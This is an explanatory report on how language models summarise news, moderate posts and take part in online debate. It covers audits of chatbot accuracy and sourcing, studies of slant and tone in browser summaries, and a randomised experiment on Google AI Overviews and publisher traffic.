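# How language models shape public information: news summaries, content moderation and online debate

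## Three ways a language model stands between the public and the news

A language model is a system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise and classify text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, made many people familiar with talking to one. Since then, companies have put language models into products that people already used to follow public affairs. Search engines show a machine-written answer above the links. Social media platforms use models to judge whether a post breaks their rules, and chatbots answer questions about the day's news, sometimes publicly under other people's posts. Researchers study how this changes the information people get and what they come to believe, though the effect on beliefs is much harder to establish.

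### How one system summarises, classifies and replies

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which a company first adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. The company then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question with an answer rather than more questions.

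When a language model summarises an 800-word newspaper article about a city council's vote to close a high street to cars, its input is the article plus an instruction such as "summarise this in two sentences". The probability of each next word depends on the article, so the summary will mostly be about it. But the summary may include the vote count and omit the shopkeepers' petition, and the procedure keeps no list of the facts left out. The summary can also include a detail that was never in the article, because words that are likely to come next can still be false.

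For a classification, the answer shrinks to a label. Suppose a resident posts that somebody should teach the councillors a lesson they will feel for a week. The input is the post, the platform's rule against threats, and a request to answer "violates" or "allowed". Say the model gives the first word a probability of 0.7. If the platform removes posts above 0.6, this one comes down; if the cut-off is 0.8, it stays up. People at the company choose the cut-off, and moving it trades wrongly removed posts against missed threats. (Some systems skip the score and simply act on whichever label the model writes.)

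For a reply, the input is the conversation so far and the output is the next message. When a second resident asks "did the council consult anybody?", the model answers, and the input for the next question includes everything before it. Many chatbots also search the web first and add the pages they find to the input. This is nearly essential for news, because the model's training text stops at a past date.

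The user's words are rarely the only instructions a model receives. The company places a system prompt ahead of them, a standing text that the user usually can't see. It can set the tone and length of answers, which sources to prefer and how to handle contested political questions. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction always to mention the main objection to a policy, changes the answers that millions of people get on the same day, without retraining the model. Residents asking about the high street would notice, at most, that the answers had started to mention the shopkeepers. Training can also produce a slant that no one asked for in the prompt, which researchers call latent bias.

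### Summariser, moderator, participant

The most widely seen summariser is probably Google's AI Overview, a summary shown on the results page for some searches. According to Google's guide for website owners, the system first retrieves pages from the search index using the ordinary ranking system. It also runs several related searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include one on herbicides and one on removing weeds without chemicals. The model then writes a response from the retrieved pages and links to some of them. According to an earlier Google guide, *AI features and your website*, the summary appears only when the company's systems rate it a useful addition to the normal results, and often it does not appear.

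Content moderation means removing, labelling, restricting or downranking other people's posts under a platform's rules. The resident's remark about the councillors is a typical case, because it is ugly and could be a threat or just bluster. If the model's label leads the platform to remove the remark, the rest of the town can't read it, whereas readers of a summary at least have a text they can doubt.

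As a participant, a model writes messages in the discussion itself. On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. People can also hide their use of a model. For example, someone who wants the high street closed could run twenty accounts that pose as residents and have a model write their arguments. How much such messages sway readers may depend a good deal on who readers think wrote them.

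A search engine ranks pages, and a social media feed orders posts, typically by how likely each user is to react to them. These earlier intermediaries shape what people see but don't change the wording. An article on the second page of search results still has its author's sentences, and a persistent reader can find it. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) compares generative search to a librarian who summarises the books at the desk instead of pointing visitors to them. This gives the intermediary control over framing, meaning the choice of words, emphasis and context that steers how readers understand accurate facts. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) notes that omissions are also harder to detect when a system merges its sources than when it ranks them.

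Newspapers have long cut and reworded the copy they buy from news agencies, but a newspaper prints one version for all its readers, and libraries keep it. A chatbot's version of a story may be shown only once, to one reader. A researcher who wants to know what the public read about the story has no archive to consult, and has to ask the chatbot the same questions again and hope the answers resemble the ones people got.

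### From a sentence on a screen to public opinion

A slanted summary can change public opinion in several steps. The model produces the summary, some people come across it (exposure), and some of those people read it (attention). Some readers then change their beliefs. These individual changes, together with what people pass on to one another, add up to a shift in aggregate opinion, which shows up in polls and elections.

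An AI summary changes average public opinion less than it changes its readers' opinions, because only some people see it and fewer read it. Suppose a fifth of adults see an AI summary of a tax proposal, half of them read it, and reading it raises support by 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Average support among all adults then rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 points. That change is too small to distinguish from chance with two ordinary polls of 1,000 people, one taken before the summary appeared and one after.

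Even a persuasive chatbot can have limited influence if few people talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate what a campaign would pay per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting the voter to the message. The estimate was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The paper nevertheless concluded in May 2025 that chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Exposure to AI text has grown since then.

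Different kinds of study measure different steps, and a good result on one says little about the next.

| Step | Study that measures it | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model output | Audit: researchers collect a system's outputs and score them | Whether anybody read them |
| Exposure and attention | Usage data such as browsing records, or surveys that ask people about their habits | What readers took from the text |
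| Individual belief | Randomised experiment: chance decides who gets the AI text and who does not | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it occurs outside the study |
| Aggregate opinion | Opinion survey, repeated over time | What caused the movement |

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), an audit, compared the sources behind Google's traditional results, its AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini. The sources differed substantially, and AI Overviews and Gemini had the fewest in common. Websites that block Google's AI crawler (the program that collects pages for its models) were significantly less likely to appear as sources in the AI answers than in the traditional results. Searches with the same intent also got inconsistent answers. The audit shows that people who ask about the same matter through different Google products get different material. It would take an experiment to find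 out whether they also form different opinions.

Researchers usually report experimental results as an effect size, often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual answers). If people who read the summary of the tax proposal average 54 points of support, those who did not average 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2. With a standard deviation of 10, the same 4 points would give 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.2, a randomly chosen summary reader will be more supportive than a randomly chosen non-reader about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

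Detecting small effects takes large samples. An experiment needs roughly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and more than 6,000 in each for a d of 0.05. Small effects can still matter. If answers follow a bell curve around 50 and everybody moves up by those 4 points, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to 58%, which would be enough to decide many referendums. This assumes that everybody moves, so the overall effect depends heavily on how many people the models reach.

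### How many people get news this way

Surveys can count people who open a chatbot or notice an AI summary, but not people whose feed a model has filtered or who argued online with a model they thought was a person. The reach of chatbots and summaries is therefore much better known than that of AI moderation or AI accounts posing as people.

The broadest survey of chatbot use for news is the *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the report. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source of news.

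In the youngest age group, 17% get news from chatbots, compared with 5% in the oldest, and use grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34. Use is also higher among people who already follow the news closely: 18% of the most intensive news consumers get news from chatbots, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. It is higher at the political extremes too (16% on the far left, 15% on the far right), which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to greater interest in news there. So the people most exposed to chatbot news tend to have other sources to check it against, and many probably have settled views, which should make them harder to persuade than the average citizen.

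The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the report's national figures. Use roughly doubled in Greece, to 12%, and in South Korea, to 14%, while Britain stayed at 4% and the United States at 6%. A later survey by the Pew Research Center seems to conflict with the American figure. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9%, and that the share who never do fell from 75% to 65%. The two surveys can both be right because they asked different questions at different times. The Institute asked about weekly use early in the year, while Pew asked in August how often people get news this way, and occasional use can spread while weekly use stays the same.

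Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, making this the most common use. Others get the latest news (35%), ask for summaries (34%), judge whether a source is reliable (33%) or make a story easier to understand (30%). The order varies by country. Summaries rank first in Britain and Canada. In Hong Kong, Turkey, Hungary and Romania, where press freedom or trust in the news is low, people use chatbots comparatively often to evaluate sources. When they do, the model can influence which journalism they believe, as well as what they learn about events.

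Chatbot users are much more likely than non-users to trust news from AI chatbots (44% against 17%). Across all respondents, 20% trust it, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The survey cannot show whether trust leads people to try chatbots or using chatbots builds trust. Speed and ease seem to attract people more than trust does, though. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a separate nine-country survey in which 64% chose a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

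Far more people encounter AI text without looking for it. In the survey that Simon describes, 57% of respondents had seen an AI answer or summary in a search engine in the past week. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though some of that rise may be people noticing them more. Exposure also depends heavily on where companies launch these features. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the share of people who encountered them weekly ranged from 70% in Argentina to 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews.

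These figures cover searches on any subject, so the share of people who see an AI summary of a news event must be lower. Google does not show AI Overviews for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows a row of articles instead. The Reuters Institute found that in Britain, a search for the latest news on the Iran war brings up no AI Overview, but a background question about the war can. News publishers also add their own summaries. In the nine-country survey, 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week.

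## How AI summaries change the news: accuracy, slant and tone

To answer a question about the news, a chatbot has to find relevant pages, choose among them, summarise them, add any background the reader needs and name its sources. It can fail at each step. A browser that summarises an article the reader already has open skips the first two steps, which makes a large difference to accuracy. A summary that gets every fact right can still be calmer, angrier or more partisan than the article, so researchers also measure slant and tone.

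### Where a news answer goes wrong

The richest collection of failures is in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU members asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity about current events.

Sometimes an AI assistant's search finds nothing current. At the end of May 2025, three weeks after Pope Leo XIV was elected, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the Pope was Francis. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. One of the two links under ChatGPT's answer led to the Wikipedia article on Yle.

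In other cases the search works but the model relies on the wrong page. When the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini answered Radio France's question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke. Some wrong choices are much harder to spot. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a BBC article in Hindi that puts Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. Chatbots asked about the article answered with 10 to 12%, a figure they had found on English-language pages. That figure may be correct for another year or another definition, but it isn't what the article reported.

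Shortening a source can make a true figure misleading. ChatGPT generated an answer for the Belgian broadcaster VRT stating that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough data to investigate only 29, so climate change had intensified 25 of the 29 events analysed, or 86%.

The best-known compression error happened on the iPhone in December 2024, when Apple's software condensed several BBC alerts into one notification. It appeared under the BBC's name and began with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. It complained, and in January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

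Models also add claims and judgments to the news. In an answer to the German broadcaster ZDF, Copilot connected Musk's departure as an adviser to Donald Trump with the argument about the salute, implying that one had caused the other. ChatGPT described Trump's method of calculating tariffs as simplistic and even flawed, and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

That last case is also an attribution error, the kind of error broadcasters feel most vulnerable to. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported critics' views. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to the union and the city council that appear in none of its sources. Of all the answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them.

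Most chatbot errors seem to come from finding and choosing sources, at least for questions about details. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant, and in 33% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. It had found the right source and misread it in only 3%.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

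For the BBC/EBU study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions. These were based on what audiences search for, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Some broadcasters added local questions. 271 journalists judged more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the distinction between opinion and fact, and editorialising (value judgements that the cited source does not contain). An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

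Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any severity. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

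The assistants differed widely, but mostly in sourcing. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, Copilot in 37%, ChatGPT in 36% and Perplexity in 30%. All four had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers. Gemini produced 57% of the significant sourcing issues in the study, and excluding it lowers the share of answers with such issues from 31% to 18%. More than half of Gemini's answers credited a broadcaster with information in a way that nobody could check, and 42% had no link to a specific page.

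The test prompts may have contributed to this fault. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the BBC and EBU suspect that Gemini responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster without drawing on that material. Ordinary users rarely make such a request, so they probably see this fault less often than the journalists did.

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same assistants six months earlier, so it can compare the two rounds for its own answers. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance. The drop is more impressive because the BBC mostly tested paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second. But the international project had to fix its questions further in advance, so the second round included fewer fast-moving stories, which are the hardest. The share with a significant accuracy issue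 fell only from 31% to 25%, which could well be chance with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. Nearly all of that improvement came from Gemini and Copilot.

The broadcasters were still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. By then the assistants had changed a good deal, and other groups had run newer tests.

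Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots every day for two weeks in February 2026, with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had published within the previous day or so, in six languages. The average score was 88%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. In a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, eight AI search tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time when they had to cite news articles (Fortune, 2025). The tools have clearly improved a lot, though the two tasks are too different to measure by how much.

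Multiple-choice tests can overstate a chatbot's accuracy, though, because the right answer is among the options. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other five languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Subtle false assumptions in the questions also reduced accuracy, from 88 to 96% on well-formed questions to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. The model misled most often accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. People who half remember a headline are likely to make this kind of mistake when they ask about it.

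Chatbots still do much worse on open questions about politics. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the evaluator Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. These results are compatible with the high scores on BBC stories, because a multiple-choice answer makes only one claim, while an answer about an election may make twenty, any of which could be wrong.

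The BBC/EBU study left out Google's AI Overviews because Google showed none for most of the study's questions. The main test of AI Overviews covers general knowledge more than news. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled. The AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports Google's objection that the question set contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The second criticism seems fair, especially for news.

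The answers improved from the first round to the second, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages failed to confirm rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Among the 5,380 sources that the AI Overviews cited, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. So readers who follow the usual advice to check the source will often find that the page doesn't confirm the answer, even when the answer is right.

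### Summaries of one article

Summarising the page on the screen is a much easier task for a browser. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested such summaries in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. They drew political articles from 15 American news outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right. A program opened each article in each browser and used the built-in summary function, as a reader would. All three browsers produced valid summaries for 13,777 articles, giving 41,331 summaries, collected in February and March 2026.

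The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.5, to split every summary into sentences and compare each sentence with the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). Summaries of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets were about equally accurate.

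To check how well GPT-5.5 marked other models' work, people labelled 880 of the sentences by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 94% of the time. Two people who labelled the same 269 sentences agreed on 87% of them, so the accuracy scores are about as good as human ones.

Of the 163 hand-labelled sentences that the article did not support, the largest group mixed up who had said or done what, typically because the summary had merged statements by two people into one. Others overstated what the article said. For example, one summary said Trump had made no attempt to reconcile with his former rival Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made "few attempts". Twenty of the 163 were nonetheless true, because the model had added correct background or, in one case, corrected a mistake in the article. Nine were entirely invented, including one that inserted a Michigan court case about "fake electors"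 into the summary of an article about Trump's criminal trial in Manhattan.

A low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per summary. Only nine of the 880 sentences in the sample, about 1%, were invented, but they were spread over nine of the 90 summaries, so one summary in ten contained something made up. Summaries in the sample average about ten sentences. If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, and errors occur independently, the chance that a summary has no contradiction is 0.975 to the tenth power, or 0.78. Roughly 22% of summaries would then contain at least one contradiction.

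The true share of summaries with a contradiction is probably somewhat lower. Under the same assumptions, only 15% of summaries would have no unsupported sentences, while the audit found 12% for Chrome, 25% for Edge and 42% for Comet. Either the errors cluster in certain summaries or some summaries are much shorter than others, and both would reduce the share with a contradiction.

The BBC and EBU study found faults in 45% of answers, while Xia and colleagues described AI summaries as broadly accurate, largely because the first study counted answers and the second counted sentences. The gap narrows when whole summaries are compared with whole answers. About three quarters of the browser summaries had at least one sentence that the article did not fully support, which is close to the 81% of chatbot answers in which journalists found some issue. The 20% of answers with a significant accuracy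 problem also look similar to the 22% of summaries with a contradiction.

Despite the similarity, the errors in the browser audit were less severe. Many of the contradictions were trivial, such as a plural in place of a singular, and a journalist would be unlikely to call them materially misleading. The browser summaries are better mainly because the browser only has to summarize the page on the screen. It cannot pick an article from 2006 instead of today's, and it cannot make the chatbots' most common error, bad sourcing, because the page is the source. The browser summaries also came from newer models, about nine months after the broadcasters collected the chatbots' answers.

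The judges also differed. Public broadcasters lose readers to AI answers and campaign for rules on AI companies, so they have an interest in the outcome. They hid the assistants' names from the journalists and had a second person check every issue marked as significant, which should have removed the weakest complaints. GPT-5.5 has no such interest, but it only checked the sentences in each summary against the article. A faithful summary of an outdated story would therefore get full marks, and missing facts would go undetected. The journalists could identify missing facts, and they found significant gaps in context in 14% of answers.

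### Slant, anger and fear

Xia and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 and a smaller classifier to score every article and summary for slant and emotion. The summaries were usually milder than the articles.

| Measure | Articles with it whose summary had less | Articles without it whose summary had some | Agreement with a human scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left or right slant | 30.8% | about 5% | 80% |
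| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% | 85% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% | 80% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% | 74% |

These percentages overstate the change somewhat. If the scorer wrongly marks a neutral article as slanted and then marks its summary correctly, the audit counts a reduction that never happened. The human check covered only 25 articles and 75 summaries and found 80% agreement, so such errors can't be rare. Comparing totals is safer because these errors partly cancel out. The totals show a clear fall in anger, with 41% of the articles showing none, compared with 80% of the summaries in Edge, 67% in Chrome and 59% in Comet. The reduction in slant is less certain. The share of neutral texts rose from 61% to 75% in Edge and 68% in Chrome, but only to 63% in Comet, where right-leaning texts made up 18% of both the articles and the summaries.

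In the most contentious result, the browsers' summaries were more neutral than the original for 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans, but for only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Taken at face value, this means the browsers tone down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.

To find out why, the researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They observed that praise often consists of selective emphasis and friendly quotations, which disappear when a text is condensed. Criticism tends to be the substance of an article, so a faithful summary has to repeat it. But attacks on Democrats were often a side theme in articles that mainly praised Republicans, and a summary can easily drop a side theme. In the full sample, 27% of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while 14% of the anti-Republican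 articles were also pro-Democratic.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 20 articles. Scoring errors may also contribute. Only 6% of the articles were pro-Republican, compared with 31% that were anti-Republican, and wrongly marked articles tend to make up a larger share of a small category. The ratio of anti-Republican to pro-Republican pieces was 5.0 among the original articles, 5.0 in Comet's summaries, 5.2 in Chrome's and 7.2 in Edge's. Someone who read only Comet or Chrome summaries would therefore have seen about the same balance of praise and criticism of Republicans as someone who read the articles.

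Xia and colleagues think Edge may have a real bias. It toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated the sides alike. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise" summary, but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. The cause is unknown because Microsoft does not publish the instructions behind the feature. The test also missed part of the political spectrum, since the researchers had to leave out Breitbart and ZeroHedge, whose pages the browsers consistently declined to summarise.

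Earlier studies raised more concern about slant. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used 20,344 articles on five disputed issues and found a consistent pro-Democratic slant in summaries by several well-known models, strongest on gun control and health care. In the 2026 browser audit, the direction of the slant depended on the topic. The browsers gave neutral articles on gender and diversity a left-leaning summary 14% of the time and a right-leaning one 3% of the time, and immigration showed a similar pattern. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones (45% against 33%). A reader who follows one subject closely could therefore see a consistent slant that doesn't appear in the overall average.

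Newer summary products seem to shift tone towards calm more consistently than earlier models did. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries by GPT-3.5 and three small open models differed in sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) from their sources. Averaged over news interviews and product reviews, the sentiment differed in 21.86% of cases. Among the interviews, 9 to 13% of summaries turned a negative text neutral, and 7 to 9% turned a neutral text negative. In the browser audit, about 17% of summaries went from negative to neutral and only 4 to 5% went the other way. The two studies used different texts and scoring methods.

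Fear is the exception, because on immigration, the Middle East and crime, the browsers' summaries added fear to calm articles at least as often as they removed it from fearful ones. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles whose summaries were more fearful in all three browsers. They found that the summaries usually kept the alarming claim but dropped the hedges and background around it, and rarely invented threats. One article opened with firefighters having a blaze under control, then described how it began. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out.

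### Mirror-image requests

The source article limits the wording of a summary, but nothing comparable limits a chatbot's wording when a user asks for an argument or an assessment. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no side openly but treats matching requests from the left and the right differently. They paired subjects with similar roles in American politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each.

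In one pair of prompts, GPT-5.5 was asked for a critique of Christianity and a critique of Islam. For Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms and blamed the religion and its institutions. For Islam, it first declined to make a blanket attack, then wrote a shorter critique of particular laws, governments and extremist movements, with reminders that Muslims differ widely. Either answer would be defensible alone. The bias is visible only when the two are compared, and chatbot users normally see only one.

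Phan and colleagues score models on two measures. *Sentiment consistency* is high when both answers in a pair use similar framing, caveats and scrutiny. A model could score well on this by hedging every answer, so *helpfulness consistency* measures whether it gives a real answer. A model that enthusiastically argued whatever it was asked to would score well on helpfulness but badly on sentiment. On sentiment consistency, where 100% would mean no detectable difference in any pair, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the commercial models, 47.4%. The newer Grok 4.3 scored 25.2%. Helpfulness scores were much higher, mostly between 64% and 88%.

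The very poor sentiment scores depend on a strict judge. GPT-5.5 judged the texts using a list of 38 manipulation techniques and was also one of the models tested, though the models ranked the same with other judges. The researchers also decide which subjects are mirror images, which can build a bias into the test. The prompts require one-sided texts, whereas most people who use chatbots for news want a follow-up answer or an explanation, so the scores are a poor guide to how slanted those responses are.

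The study shows that training can reduce unequal treatment. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about a thousand prompts and rewarded it for answers that were balanced and helpful. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, above every commercial model they tested.

### What a neutral tone leaves out

Whether calmer news is better is partly a matter of values. In its favour, Xia and colleagues cite research in which partisan coverage makes people more hostile to the other party, and negative coverage lowers well-being and drives people away from the news. Experiments with readers would be needed to show whether calmer summaries reverse any of these effects. The browsers also remove some material that is no loss to anyone, such as clickbait, which they stripped from 87% of the few articles that had any.

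The case against an even tone is that tone carries information. A reporter who writes angrily about a hospital scandal is telling readers that it matters and that somebody is to blame. Open partisanship also lets readers see where the writer stands and make allowances. An even-toned summary of a partisan article may still rely on that article's selection of facts, but without the language that would alert readers to its slant. A sober tone is also not evidence of balance. When Czech Radio asked about Chinese exports, Copilot drew on an article about a debate between two speakers with opposing views and reported only one of those views.

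A calm summary can keep the writer's judgement or leave it out. Suppose a local paper publishes an editorial calling the closure of the high street a betrayal of the shopkeepers. One summary might read "The paper argues that the council has betrayed the shopkeepers", and another "The article discusses how the closure affects shopkeepers". Both are calm, but a reader would learn only from the first that the paper is accusing somebody. Xia and colleagues found a similar pair of summaries. Comet's summary reported that an article "argues that blaming Trump" was misleading, while Edge's first said that it "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and then gave the argument.

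GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore opinions that a text only quotes or paraphrases, so the audit counts a summary as neutral whether it attributes an accusation to the accuser or leaves it out. Attributing the accusation seems close to ideal because it calms the tone and keeps the point, while leaving it out deprives readers of the reason the article was written. It is unknown how many of the milder summaries, which 31% of slanted articles received, are of each kind. That split matters more for the quality of public information than the 31% itself.

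## What people read and think after an AI summary

An AI summary that drops an article's central accusation does less harm if people go on to read the article, but many people on Google don't. Researchers know much less about what readers learn from a summary or whether it changes their opinions, because most of the evidence on this comes from online studies in which people read a short text and answer questions straight afterwards.

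### Two weeks without AI Overviews

The best evidence on reading is a randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and followed each of them for two weeks in January and February 2026. They used a Chrome extension to give each person one of three versions of Google search, chosen at random. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview before they saw it and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page.

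Google generated an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, showing the overview instead of hiding it cut organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other websites) by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. It also raised the share of searches without an organic click from 54% to 72%. Clicks on advertisements and on Google's own pages hardly changed.

Those figures come from the April draft. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) summarises the version revised in June, in which the loss of clicks is 39.8% and the increase in searches without a click is 34.5%. The underlying numbers changed very little. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the averages moved to 0.37 and 0.62 clicks, and the number of searches analysed fell from 70,132 to 68,089. The June version's new results, on the kinds of search affected and what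 people did after clicking, are more useful than these revisions.

Since most searches had no overview, the loss across all searches was smaller. In the April draft, people using ordinary Google made 0.52 organic clicks per search and people without overviews made 0.64, so overviews reduced websites' organic clicks from Google by about 19%. This figure is closer to the effect on the web as a whole. The loss will vary greatly between sites because it was concentrated in searches for information. For searches aimed at a particular website or a purchase, the effect was not distinguishable from zero, though the sample of these searches was smaller.

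The position of the overview seems to matter too. More than 80% of overviews were at the top of the page, and hiding these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60. Hiding the ones further down made no difference (0.68 against 0.69). But Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for searches where people would click anyway, so moving an overview down might not restore the clicks. Agarwal and Sen report that links within the overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks.

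At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The survey is weak evidence for the claim about users' experience, because more than 95% of participants had noticed no change or weren't sure, and people who notice no change will presumably rate Google as they would have before. Saving half a minute on a search is a benefit, but it may not affect a rating on a five-point scale. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes two other randomised experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people needed for a task. Still, if people valued AI Overviews highly, more participants would have noticed that the summaries were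 gone.

The AI Mode group made the fewest organic clicks, 0.36 per search, and gave markedly lower ratings. But many of its members uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed are no longer comparable with the other groups.

### What random hiding adds

Before this experiment, researchers mostly compared searches that had an AI Overview with searches that did not. But Google tends to show overviews for questions, and somebody who asks how long to boil an egg may be less likely to open a website whether or not an overview appears. Comparing the same searches before and after Google introduced the feature has a different weakness, because much else changed in those years. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites the marketing firm Seer Interactive, which found that click-through rates fell by 41% in a year even on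 searches without an AI Overview. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute such a decline to the overviews.

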